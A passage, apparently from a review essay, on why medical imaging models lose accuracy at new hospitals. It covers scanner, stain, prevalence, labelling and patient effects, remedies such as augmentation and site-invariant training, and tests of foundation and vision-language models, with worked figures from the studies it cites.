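Camelyon17, the tissue collection on which equally accurate models ranged from chance to 95% at a new hospital, has the same weakness. Ryu and colleagues point out that none of its slides was scanned on more than one machine. Tests on it can therefore show that models fail at another hospital, but can't separate the effects of scanner, stain and patients.

Researchers still use its images. They are one of three parts of PathoROB, a test that *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) introduced to measure how strongly foundation models respond to differences between hospitals. For each image, PathoROB examines the images with the most similar features. It counts those with the same tissue type from another hospital (*SO*) and those with another tissue type from the same hospital (*OS*), and computes

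$$RI=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

The seven models in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* had average scores between 0.47 and 0.86 across the three parts. A score below 0.5 means the hospital influences the features more than the tissue type does.

The researchers then retrained the models to produce similar features for matching PLISM images with different stains and scanners. This raised the averages to between 0.84 and 0.91, with the largest gains on Camelyon images. Since the retraining used no images from the Camelyon hospitals, stain and scanner probably account for much of the difference between those hospitals. The gains may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used PathoROB scores to choose which version of each retrained model to keep.

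### Changes that did little harm

Some equipment changes hardly mattered. Thiringer and colleagues had two scanners of the same Hamamatsu model, and people couldn't tell the two scanners' images apart. In Ryu's study, the two Leica scanners produced similar colours, while the other makers' scanners produced noticeably different ones. This fits the fixation study, where the network performed fairly well on images from a second Leica model. In Guo's study, networks trained to detect a virus in throat tumours did about equally well on CT scans from either of two scanner makers.

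A change is more likely to be harmless if it does not alter the features the model uses for the task. The visibility of a change is a poor guide to its effect on the model. Switching from a soft to a sharp CT kernel visibly changes the image but barely affected how confidently Soliman's network detected nodules. It did affect their measured diameter, which depends on where the network places the edge.

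The fourth premise is therefore right that clinical images often differ measurably from training images. But a model may still perform well on them, and the same change may reduce its accuracy on one task but not on another.

### Gradual changes and sudden errors

CT images can change gradually with the reconstruction settings. Soliman compared an older reconstruction method with a newer one set to 30%, 50% and 70% strength. Four simple pixel measurements distinguished the newer images from the older ones with an AUC of 0.91, 0.98 and 0.99, respectively. When the reconstruction kernel changed from soft to sharp, the network's internal features moved in nearly the same direction for scanners from four makers, with a cosine similarity of 0.91–0.96, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

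The output of a ReLU network can't jump either, though it can change very steeply. Most sudden errors come from applying thresholds to the output. A nodule whose measured size changes from 5.9 to 6.2 mm moves into another follow-up category. A small shift in every logit can move many patients across a threshold at once, which may partly explain the Regensburg result.

When a hospital replaces a scanner, its images change in a single step, and the size of the visible difference may not predict how much performance a model loses. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained networks to find dividing cells in breast-cancer slides from four scanners. The average F1 score was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when a network trained on one scanner's images was tested on another's. A standard measure of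 the distance between two sets of images, based on how easily a classifier can tell them apart, didn't reflect these losses.

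## New hospitals, new patients and disease frequency

A new hospital usually has different patients as well as different scanners. Some of the errors a model makes there aren't failures to extrapolate. If the disease is rarer at the new hospital, most of the model's warnings can be wrong even though it classifies diseased and healthy images as well as before.

### When only the disease frequency changes

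Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and both stay fixed. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its flags that are right, is

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)}$$

where *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the prevalence. The table applies the formula to 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals.

| Prevalence | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Share of flags that are right |
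|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 270/340 = 79% |
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 18/116 = 16% |

The model's negative answers are slightly more reliable at the second hospital, where 99.8% of unflagged patients are healthy, compared with 95.5% at the first.

Simple arithmetic can adjust the model's stated probabilities to the new prevalence. If they were well calibrated before and only the prevalence has changed, then

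$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{p_{\text{new}}/(1-p_{\text{new}})}{p_{\text{old}}/(1-p_{\text{old}})}$$

A drop in disease frequency from 30% to 2% multiplies the odds of disease by about 0.048. A predicted risk of 90% then corresponds to an actual risk of 30%, and a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of 4.5%.

Unfamiliar anatomy can make more of the model's flags wrong even when prevalence stays the same. Suppose prevalence is still 30%, but many patients at the new hospital have a harmless feature that the network misclassifies as disease, so specificity drops to 60%. The model now flags 280 of the 700 healthy patients, and only 49% of its flags are correct. Correcting for prevalence doesn't help, because the network is misreading the images. A hospital that tracks only the share of flags that are correct can't distinguish this problem from a change in prevalence.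 To do that, it has to measure sensitivity and specificity on patients whose diagnosis it knows.

Prevalence is rarely the only thing that changes. In a hospital where few patients have a disease, those who do may also be at an earlier stage, when the signs are fainter, so the model's sensitivity may fall too.

### How much accuracy models lose

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that tested a diagnostic model both on data like its training data and at other sites. Only six studies met the review's criteria, all using CT or MRI. The median fall in AUC at other sites was about 0.03, and specificity fell by up to 24 percentage points. Sensitivity was above 85% in most of the external tests.

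Their own data only partly support this summary. Four of the six studies gave both sensitivity and specificity.

| Task | Sensitivity, internal → external | Specificity, internal → external |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 and influenza, chest CT | 87.9% → 83.4% | 87.2% → 91.2% |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 96% → 95% | 68% → 67% |
| Cancer of the upper throat, MRI | 79.5% → 74.3% | 91% → 92.8% |
| Neck fractures, CT | 85% → 86% | 94% → 70% |

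External sensitivity was above 85% in only two of the four, and specificity rose in two. The 24-point loss, from a specificity of 94% to 70%, comes from a single study, in which Harper and colleagues tested a competition-winning fracture detector on 50 older trauma patients with fractures and 50 without. The detector correctly classified about 35 of the 50 patients without fractures. With so few patients, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, but even 81% is well below 94%.

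A change in prevalence alone can't explain this loss, because specificity depends only on the patients without fractures. Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in anatomy or differences in scan quality may be responsible. If 2% of patients had fractures, the loss would reduce the share of flags that are correct from 22% to under 6%.

Suleman and colleagues also cite a larger review, *External validation of deep learning algorithms for radiologic diagnosis*, by Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022). Of the 86 algorithms it covered, 81% did worse on external data than on internal data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. If changing hospitals made no difference, only about half should have done worse. Selection may explain some of the excess, because developers tend to publish the version of a model with the best internal score, which is partly luck.

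### Breast masses at a second hospital

*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested three networks trained on mammograms from Duke University. One, VGG-16, is a standard image classifier. The other two, ProtoPNet and IAIA-BL, compare a new mass with typical masses learned from the training images, which is fairly close to the local fitting that Elton describes. IAIA-BL was also trained to ignore the tissue around the mass.

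At Emory University, the networks' AUC for separating cancers from benign masses averaged 0.12 lower. The sensitivities and specificities below are calculated from the study's counts of right and wrong answers.

| Network | AUC, Duke → Emory | Sensitivity, Duke → Emory | Specificity, Duke → Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.84 → 0.74 | 83% → 96% | 57% → 14% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.88 → 0.69 | 81% → 81% | 81% → 46% |
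| VGG-16 | 0.88 → 0.80 | 81% → 96% | 83% → 43% |

The average fall of 0.12 comes from one outside site with 103 images of 58 masses. A second set of images, from the company iCAD, included only two benign cases, too few for a meaningful AUC. For each network, the 95% confidence intervals at Duke and Emory overlap. The three falls also aren't independent evidence, because the networks share an underlying design and used the same images.

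Specificity fell by 35 to 43 percentage points, much more than AUC. Moffett and colleagues had set each network's threshold so that it missed fewer than 20% of the cancers in the Duke test images, and they kept that threshold at Emory. A larger share of the benign masses at Emory scored above it, and for two of the networks a larger share of the cancers did too. The scores seem to have shifted as a whole, as in the tissue-fixation study, and the networks also became worse at ranking the cases.

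The two networks that compare masses with stored examples lost 0.10 and 0.19 in AUC, while VGG-16 lost 0.08. One would expect this order if local fitting transfers badly, but with so few images the differences are too small to be strong evidence.

Misleading cues in the surrounding tissue probably don't explain IAIA-BL's drop in performance. On average, 94% of the image areas that most influenced the model at Duke lay inside the box radiologists had drawn around the mass, compared with nearly 100% at Emory. Emory's boxes were looser, which inflates its figure. The measure also can't rule out misleading cues inside the box, such as a scanner's typical sharpness or contrast.

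### Brain tumours after surgery

The choice of loss function can affect how well a model transfers. *Post-Operative Glioma Segmentation via Loss Stabilization, Normalization and Subspace Attention* (Crisan and Borza, 2026) trained networks to outline brain tumours and related damage on MRI scans taken after surgery. It used a collection of 594 scans, held back 48 patients for internal testing, and then tested the networks on 100 scans from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

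The Dice score for the whole lesion fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for a network trained with generalised Dice loss, which automatically weights each kind of tissue by its volume. The score fell about half as much, from 0.91 to 0.84, for a network of the same design trained with a combination of ordinary Dice loss and cross-entropy, using weights that the researchers set by hand.

Part of each drop may have causes other than distribution shift. Crisan and Borza also report how nnU-Net, a widely used network, scores on each collection when trained on data from that collection.

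| Network | Original collection | UCSF | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, trained separately for each collection | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Combined loss, trained on the original collection | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Generalised Dice loss, trained on the original collection | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

Even a network trained on UCSF scans scored 0.07 lower there than its counterpart did on the original collection. The UCSF scans may simply be harder to outline, or their reference outlines less consistent. The network with the combined loss was 0.03 behind nnU-Net on both collections, so the difficulty of the scans could account for its whole fall. With generalised Dice loss, the gap to nnU-Net grew, and the growth gives a rough estimate of the loss caused by the shift:

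$$(0.87-0.73)-(0.94-0.88)=0.08$$

This comparison is rough because the UCSF scores for nnU-Net come from an earlier paper and may cover different scans. The combined-loss network also scored only 0.59 at UCSF on the cavity left by surgery, well below the 0.76 of the nnU-Net trained there, a weakness that the whole-lesion score doesn't show.

Crisan and Borza think that generalised Dice loss makes a network depend on the proportions of each tissue at the training site. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the proportions. They also don't report training runs with different random seeds, so some of the difference between the two losses could be due to chance.

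### A haemorrhage detector that kept much of its accuracy

Some models transfer better. In *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Peña Gutiérrez and Bustacara Medina (2026) developed a model that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT. They used 6,000 scans from three institutions in the United States and Brazil, 1,000 of them for testing. They then tested the model, without retraining it, on scans from a hospital in Iraq and several imaging centres in New Delhi.

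| Test data | Scans | AUC per slice | AUC per scan | Scans with bleeding missed | Scans without bleeding flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Brazil | 1,000 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 9% | 4% |
| Iraq | 75 | 0.960 | 0.914 | 19% | 15% |
| India | 472 | 0.937 | 0.905 | 14% | 21% |

The AUC of 0.960 in Iraq is for single slices of a scan. A doctor needs to know whether the patient is bleeding, and the AUC for whole scans fell by about 0.07 in both countries. The slice figures may make the model look better because a large bleed, which is easier to detect, appears in many slices and is counted more often than a small one.

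Only 36 of the Iraqi scans showed bleeding, and the AUC of 0.914 has a margin of error of about ±0.06. The fall in India is too large to be due to chance.

The model's AUC was above 0.9 in both countries, which is still hard to reconcile with Elton's claim that networks have no hope of extrapolating outside their training distribution. Three quarters of the Indian scans had 0.625 mm slices, whereas the training scans had 3–5 mm slices. The thin-slice scans were therefore out-of-distribution under the probability definition, yet the model ranked the Indian scans about as well as the Iraqi ones, which had 5 mm slices.

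#### Why it may have transferred well

CT measures density on a standard scale, so fresh blood has a similar value on different machines. Peña Gutiérrez and Bustacara Medina gave their network three versions of each slice, with the contrast set for brain, for blood near the skull, and for bone. They also randomly moved, distorted and blurred the training slices and added noise. On the internal test set, the network's slice AUC was 0.800 with only the brain setting and no random changes, and 0.972 with all three settings and the random changes. They didn't repeat this comparison on the Iraqi or Indian scans, so it doesn't show what helped the model transfer.

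Detecting intracranial hemorrhage may also be a favourable task. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* combined 51 studies and found a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. Results were nearly the same for models tested on private data and those tested on public data. But this comparison doesn't measure transfer, because the two groups contained different models, and a model tested on public data may have been trained on similar scans.

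In one comparison, extra training data from the same collection seems to have added little. Peña Gutiérrez and Bustacara Medina cite an earlier system by Wang and colleagues, which had about five times as many parameters as their own model and was trained on 19,530 scans. The earlier system's slice AUC on the Iraqi data was 0.964, almost the same as their model's, although it detected more of the slices with bleeding.

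The way the model combines slices clearly affected the number of false alarms. A simpler version scored each scan by the highest probability from any slice. Its AUC was 0.900 in both countries, close to that of the full model, which considers all the slices together and in order. But at the same threshold, the simpler version flagged 64% of the Iraqi scans without bleeding and 61% of the Indian ones, compared with 15% and 21% for the full model.

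When a scan's result depends on its highest-scoring slice, more slices mean more chances of a false alarm. This could explain much of the problem in India, where scans averaged 218 slices, compared with 34 in the internal test set, but it can't explain the result in Iraq, where scans averaged 37.

#### The same model at a realistic prevalence

In each of the three test sets, 41% to 48% of the scans showed bleeding, far more than many hospitals would see. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, found bleeding in 10.5% of 2,960 head CT scans from a German university hospital. At that prevalence, 73% of the full model's flags would be correct if it had the same error rates as on the internal test set, but only 33% would be correct with its error rates in India.

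### Age, sex and ethnicity

An average score can hide large differences between groups of patients. Suleman and colleagues mention chest X-ray models that missed disease more often in Black patients. Developers can try to correct such gaps, but a correction that works at the training hospital may not work elsewhere.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models made fair on data like their training data often weren't fair in new settings. Networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and as Suleman and colleagues summarise the results, models that relied less on demographic cues tended to stay fairer and more accurate at new sites.

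A correction that works at one hospital can cause errors at another. Suppose a quirk of the training hospital's data makes a network's logits for women too low by 0.5, and the developers fix this by adding 0.5 to every woman's logit. If the next hospital's data doesn't have the quirk, the correction makes women's logits too high by 0.5. A woman with a true risk of 50% then gets a predicted risk of 62%, while a man with the same risk gets 50%.

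A network that never used the patient's sex wouldn't need this correction. But Yang's finding is a tendency across models, so removing demographic information may not make a particular model fairer. Age and sex also affect the risk of many diseases, so a model that ignores them may be less accurate.

External tests are often too small to check for such gaps. Of the 103 Emory images in the breast-mass study, 49 came from Black patients and 47 from white patients, but only 27 of the 103 showed cancer. A comparison of missed cancers would use roughly a dozen images per group. The iCAD data didn't include race.

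The effect of age can also be confused with that of the hospital. Harper's older patients differed from the detector's original test cases in more than age, so the 24-point loss of specificity doesn't measure the effect of age alone. Isolating that effect would require comparing older and younger patients from the same hospital, scanned on the same machines.

### How rarely researchers test models elsewhere

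*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found external validation in only 40 of 213 studies, or 18.8%. Most of those 40 used another public benchmark, which could be just a different year's edition of the same competition. Tests on patients from independent hospitals were rare. The review also found no study that reported, in a form that could be extracted, how much performance fell with added noise, lower resolution or a change of scanner or hospital.

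A second review of the same field, *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* (Almudaimeegh, Alwashmi and Hamd, 2026), rated 59 of 117 studies as having a high risk of bias in external validation and only 21 as having a low risk. One person made all the ratings. Among studies that tested a model on outside data, the reported losses ranged from 2.5 to 15 percentage points.

In Brak's review, studies with external validation had a slightly higher average Dice score than the others, 0.905 compared with 0.887. The difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.37), and the two groups contain different models and datasets, so the comparison doesn't show that models perform as well on data from new hospitals.

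Published performance losses may understate the true losses if teams whose models fail elsewhere tend to leave those results out, or overstate them if researchers find a well-known model's failure more worth publishing than its success. There is little evidence on which effect is stronger.

Brak and colleagues looked for selective publication by plotting the Dice scores of 15 studies against their standard errors. The plot was lopsided (*p* = 0.003), but they conclude that the studies differed too much for it to confirm or rule out publication bias. Selective publication normally makes less precise studies look too good, whereas here they tended to have lower scores. This may be because Dice can't exceed 1, so scores close to 1 vary less between patients and appear more precise.

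### Patients, equipment or labels

None of these studies divides its measured loss between patients, equipment and labelling, but some of them limit what each could have contributed.

Labelling errors alone can make a model look worse. If a model is right for 90% of patients, and 5% of the new hospital's labels are wrong for unrelated reasons, its measured accuracy is

$$0.90\times0.95+0.10\times0.05=0.86$$

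The breast-mass networks predicted cancer and classified the edge of each mass, for example as smooth or spiky. Their AUC for edges fell from 0.92–0.95 at Duke to 0.63–0.68 at Emory, while their AUC for cancer fell by an average of only 0.12. Labelling probably affected the edge results much more than the cancer results. One radiologist labelled the edges in all the Duke images, but several did so at Emory, and radiologists often disagree about edges. Biopsies supplied the cancer labels at both hospitals.

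Inconsistent labels therefore probably caused some of the loss on edges, but not the loss on cancer. That loss could come from the patients, who were younger at Emory, or from the equipment. GE machines took 63 of the 78 Duke test images, while Hologic machines took all the Emory images. Emory also processed its images differently and drew looser boxes around the masses.

In the haemorrhage study, labelling errors could explain some of the false alarms in India. The original labels came from a majority vote of three radiologists, and radiologists on a later project marked bleeding in 25 scans originally labelled clear. Gaps in the later project's coverage, which Peña Gutiérrez and Bustacara Medina blame for such disagreements, can't explain these 25, because missing marks can't turn a clear scan into a positive one. If all 25 patients did have bleeding and the model had flagged them all,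 its false alarms would fall from 57 of 275 scans to 32 of 250, or from 21% to 13%. That would still be more than three times the rate on the internal test set.

The AUC fell by about as much in Iraq without thin slices, which also suggests that thin slices weren't the main cause of the loss in India. But the Iraqi patients were mostly young people with head injuries, so a different problem could have caused a similar loss there.

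To separate the causes, researchers would need to scan the same patients on both hospitals' machines and have the same radiologists label images from both hospitals. If the machines and labels made no difference, any remaining loss of accuracy would have to come from differences between the hospitals' patients.

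## Whether broader training closes the gap

A common response to failures at new hospitals is to train on more varied images. If that works, it doesn't show that the network has learned a general rule, because a network that only fits locally would improve too. Hasson and colleagues argue that dense and varied examples leave few images outside the zone they cover. If networks can learn rules, variety helps because a wrong rule that works at one hospital will probably fail at another, so training on both discourages it.

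In the enlarged-heart example, suppose all patients have chests 30 cm wide, so a heart wider than 15 cm is enlarged. Hospital A's X-rays cover a width of 40 cm, and software resizes them to 224 pixels wide. A cut-off of 84 pixels then gives the right answers. Hospital B crops its X-rays to 35 cm before the same resizing, so a normal 14 cm heart is about 90 pixels wide and the cut-off wrongly labels it enlarged.

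A network trained at both hospitals could learn to compare the heart's width with the chest's, or it could learn one cut-off for each hospital, 84 pixels for A and 96 for B. Both methods give correct answers at A and B. At a third hospital, which crops its images to 30 cm, the same normal heart is 105 pixels wide. Comparing it with the chest still works, but the heart exceeds both cut-offs, so a network using either one would wrongly label it enlarged.

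The most informative test uses a kind of variation that was absent from every training site. Success is evidence that what the network learned extends at least to that variation. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may have learned a general rule, but the wrong one.

### Training on many hospitals

In Zech's pneumonia study, the network trained on images from two hospital systems did better in Indiana than either network trained on images from one. It was also trained on more images, so the result doesn't show whether variety or quantity helped. Suleman and colleagues (2025) cite a study of 610,000 chest X-rays from five institutions, in which jointly trained models did better on outside data than models from single institutions. The same doubt applies to that result. A better test would compare networks trained on the same number of images, one using images from a single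 hospital and the other using images from several.

Suleman and colleagues also suggest that models trained at several centres lose less accuracy elsewhere. One of their examples is a 2025 system that classifies cancer spread to the bones on CT, using data from five hospitals. Its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1% on outside data, but its balanced accuracy fell more, from 86.8% to 83.4%. Their other example, a prostate MRI system, lost 0.04 in AUC, slightly more than the review's median loss. Because the models and diseases differ, these comparisons are weak evidence that training at several centres reduces the loss.

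Hospitals can contribute unlabelled images for self-supervised pretraining, in which a network might learn to produce similar features for two randomly altered copies of the same X-ray. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, pretrained a network this way on X-rays from NIH and CheXpert, then trained a simple pneumonia classifier on NIH labels. On images from a challenge run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the average AUC over three random seeds was 0.780, compared with 0.674 for a network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

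RSNA is treated as an unseen hospital, but its images come from the NIH collection, with new labels. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of a second hospital, because the alternative was a network trained on photographs rather than on a single hospital's X-rays.

*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) provides a better test of transfer by training on NIH labels and testing on CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital. Self-supervised pretraining on chest X-rays raised the AUC from 0.82 to 0.87 when only a final classifier was trained, and from 0.85 to 0.88 when part of the network was also retrained. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

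### Simulated noise, contrast and crops

Augmentation can imitate changes in equipment while keeping each image's label. A program might replace an image *x* with

$$x'=ax+b+\varepsilon$$

where *a* changes the contrast, *b* changes the brightness and ε is random noise, and then crop the result. The network learns to give the same answer despite these changes.

Training on simulated changes to images works only if the label remains correct. A crop can cut out a small nodule, and noise can hide it. The simulated change may also differ from the real one, as Soliman found with CT reconstruction kernels.

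Ryu's tissue study is fairly direct evidence that augmentation can work better than ordinary training on the same images. For the pair of scanners with the lowest agreement, varying the colours of the training images raised agreement, and varying other aspects of their appearance as well raised it further.

Developers can also prepare a network for missing images. *MM-DINOv2* (2025) describes a brain-tumour classifier that uses four MRI sequences, with entire sequences hidden at random during training. The researchers tested it with one random sequence removed from each case and scored it by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. Hiding sequences in training raised the score from 0.46 to 0.57 on internal data and from 0.41 to 0.46 on external data. Both local fitting and rule learning predict this improvement, because the training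 simulated the same change as the test.

### Synthetic images

Suleman and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Brugnara and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to add artificial multiple sclerosis lesions to the training data for a brain MRI network. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, one to make synthetic images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The MRI network's external AUC was 0.933 with the synthetic lesions and 0.836 without them.

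That is a large gain over ordinary training, but the review gives the internal AUC, 0.95, only for the version with synthetic lesions. The synthetic lesions may therefore have improved the network everywhere instead of narrowing the gap between hospitals. The review calls the improvement significant without giving a confidence interval, and it rates the risk of bias in patient selection as unclear. One of its tables also attributes the result to the prostate study. Even if the figures are right, they don't show that synthetic lesions would work better than adding real patients from more hospitals.

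Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used a different kind of synthetic image, with more informative controls. He trained MedScope-4B, a model that answers questions such as "Is there a polyp?", on images from which software had erased the lesion. In control images, the software edited a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. He measured

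$$\text{gap}=P(\text{denial}\mid\text{lesion erased})-P(\text{denial}\mid\text{lesion intact})$$

where a denial includes referring the case to a doctor. A perfect model has a gap of 1, and a model that ignores the image has a gap of 0.

An early version of the model trained with edited images had an average gap of 0.74 over three training runs, compared with 0.28 without them. Adding real healthy images to match the share of "no" answers didn't produce the same benefit, so the edited images did more than make the model answer "no" more often. On images from outside centres, the gap was 0.62 with the edited images in training and 0.39 without them.

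Synthetic images can also create a shortcut. A version trained on images with lesions erased, but without control edits, apparently learned that an edited image contains no lesion. When an unfamiliar editing tool altered another part of the image, this version missed 43% of the lesions that were still there. Training with control edits reduced this to 16–23%.

Gurram then tested whether more varied training would help with unfamiliar edits by training a version on four editing methods and testing it on a fifth. Its gap was only 0.01–0.02 larger than that of the comparison models, a difference that could easily be chance. But the finished MedScope-4B, trained on two methods, still had gaps of 0.66 and 0.64 on two unfamiliar methods, compared with 0.75 and 0.72 on the familiar ones. Its training carried over to new methods quite well, although adding more methods to the training didn't improve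 this.

Gaps in the diseases covered by training were a bigger problem. On an outside collection, MedScope-4B found none of 48 collapsed lungs. The first stage of its training had included only four images of the condition. After Gurram added patients with collapsed lungs to every stage, the model found 53 of 100 cases in new patients.

### Training a network to ignore the hospital

Site-invariant training is meant to remove information that identifies the hospital from a network's features. In the adversarial version, a second classifier is trained to identify the hospital from those features, and the network is trained to produce features that make the classifier fail.

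Bouaziz and Chebouba added adversarial training to their pretraining on NIH and CheXpert images, to discourage the network from encoding each image's source. A separate classifier could identify the source from the features with 98.9% accuracy before the change and 85.0% after it (chance is 50%). The average AUC on RSNA fell from 0.780 to 0.724, and its standard deviation across the three seeds rose from 0.020 to 0.096, so the method didn't reliably beat ordinary pretraining on the pooled images. In the later study by Bouaziz and colleagues, the AUC of an adversarially trained network rose at first, then fell as the pressure to hide the source increased.

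Such failures occur partly because a disease is more common at some hospitals than at others. If the features have the same distribution at every hospital, a classifier using these features will flag the same share of patients at each. In Zech's data, pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH, so such a classifier could not be right at both.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a method that makes the error similar across hospitals instead of making the features similar. Suppose two models have these error rates at hospitals of equal size:

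| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Average | Worst | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4% | 8% | 6% | 8% | 12% |
| Model 2 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Ordinary training on pooled data minimises the average and prefers model 1. So does a method that minimises the error at the worst hospital. Risk extrapolation imagines a hospital that differs from A in the same way as B, but twice as much, where model 1's error would be

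$$2R_B-R_A=2\times8\%-4\%=12\%$$

Model 2 is better by this standard. The method allows more errors at familiar hospitals so that the model depends less on whatever differs between them.

Penalising differences in error between groups of training images worked on coloured handwritten digits. Colour predicted the label better than shape did, but how much better varied between the groups. The penalty led the network to use shape, so it still worked when the link between colour and label reversed. In real hospitals, if one training hospital simply has more difficult patients than another, the same penalty can make the model worse at the easier hospital without making it better anywhere else. The method also assumes that future hospitals will differ in ways that resemble the differences between the training hospitals.

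### Do foundation models still encode the hospital?

Medical foundation models are trained on far more varied images than most earlier networks, but their features can still reveal where an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced an earlier version of PathoROB's robustness score. By that measure, only one of ten models, Virchow2, had features influenced more by cancer type than by hospital.

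*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the hospital could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from the features of nine of the ten models. The hospital signal also seems to have harmed diagnosis, since classification errors were traced to similar-looking images of other cancers from the same hospital. One would expect such errors from a shortcut combined with local fitting in feature space.

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises PathoROB results for 20 models, which scored from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692), but correcting both the stains and the features didn't eliminate their losses. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found that twelve pathology foundation models withstood eleven simulated changes better than older networks did. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, and mid-sized models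 such as UNI2 and Virchow2 matched or outperformed larger ones.

A hospital signal does not always cause errors. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) notes that it becomes a problem when technical differences correlate with the diagnosis, as they did in the pneumonia data.

Further training can greatly reduce the signal. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), a preprint from the company Waiv, retrained ten models to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. Their average PathoROB score rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows scores for five of them on the Camelyon part of PathoROB and on Patho-Bench, a set of diagnostic and prognostic tasks.

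| Model | Camelyon robustness, before → after | Patho-Bench score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.02 → 0.70 | 54.1 → 55.8 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.48 → 0.91 | 54.6 → 58.0 |
| UNI2-h | 0.54 → 0.90 | 55.6 → 57.3 |
| Virchow2 | 0.80 → 0.94 | 55.4 → 56.8 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.86 → 0.93 | 54.0 → 55.8 |

Before retraining, Phikon-v2's features formed clusters that partly matched the hospitals and didn't match the presence of cancer at all. Afterwards, they matched the presence of cancer much better and no longer matched the hospitals. None of the five Camelyon hospitals had supplied images for the retraining, so what the models learned carried over to new hospitals. This suggests the models learned a general way to ignore technical differences, although new hospitals may still use kinds of scanner and stain that were in the training images.

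The gains on Patho-Bench were much smaller and only loosely related to the gains in robustness. Phikon-v2 and GenBio-PathFM improved by almost the same amount there, although Phikon-v2's robustness rose ten times as much. Patho-Bench uses its own standard data splits, so these scores don't isolate performance at a new hospital.

Radiology models can still lose small details after broad pretraining. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) found that the single summary a model makes of an X-ray loses signals covering less than about 0.1% of the image, which is a spot about 7 pixels wide in a 224-by-224-pixel image. The model's features for small patches of the image still contained the signal, so a classifier that used those features could recover it.

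D'Amour's retinal networks weren't foundation models, so their differences on a new camera are little guide to how well such models transfer in ophthalmology.

### General-purpose models

General-purpose multimodal models are trained on text and images about almost every subject. If breadth alone were enough to close the gap, these models should at least base their answers on the medical image they are given. Several studies from 2026 tested whether they do by removing or altering the image.

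In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from six benchmarks without the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. Guessing may account for some of this. On balanced yes-or-no questions, a model that is 70% accurate with images would keep 71% of that accuracy by guessing at random. A stronger result came from a small text-only model that the team trained on a chest X-ray benchmark, which beat the average radiologist by more than 10% on new questions without seeing any X-rays.

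The wording of a question can act as a shortcut. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) kept each question the same but swapped the X-ray for another patient's with the opposite correct answer. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" whatever the image. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B did use the image, but changed only 48–54% of their originally correct answers. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50–73%.

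Irrelevant changes can matter as well. Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, asked four models to distinguish glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, from cancer that has spread there. They used MRI scans of 90 patients with diagnoses confirmed in the laboratory. The models could also answer "unsure". These results are for contrast-enhanced scans:

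| Model | Accuracy | Answer changed when slices were in reverse order | Answer changed when the prompt named the diagnoses in reverse order | Gave a diagnosis without the tumour slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 11% | 7% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 6% | 6% | 27% |
| MedGemma-27B | 64% | 24% | 59% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 8% | 14% | 31% |

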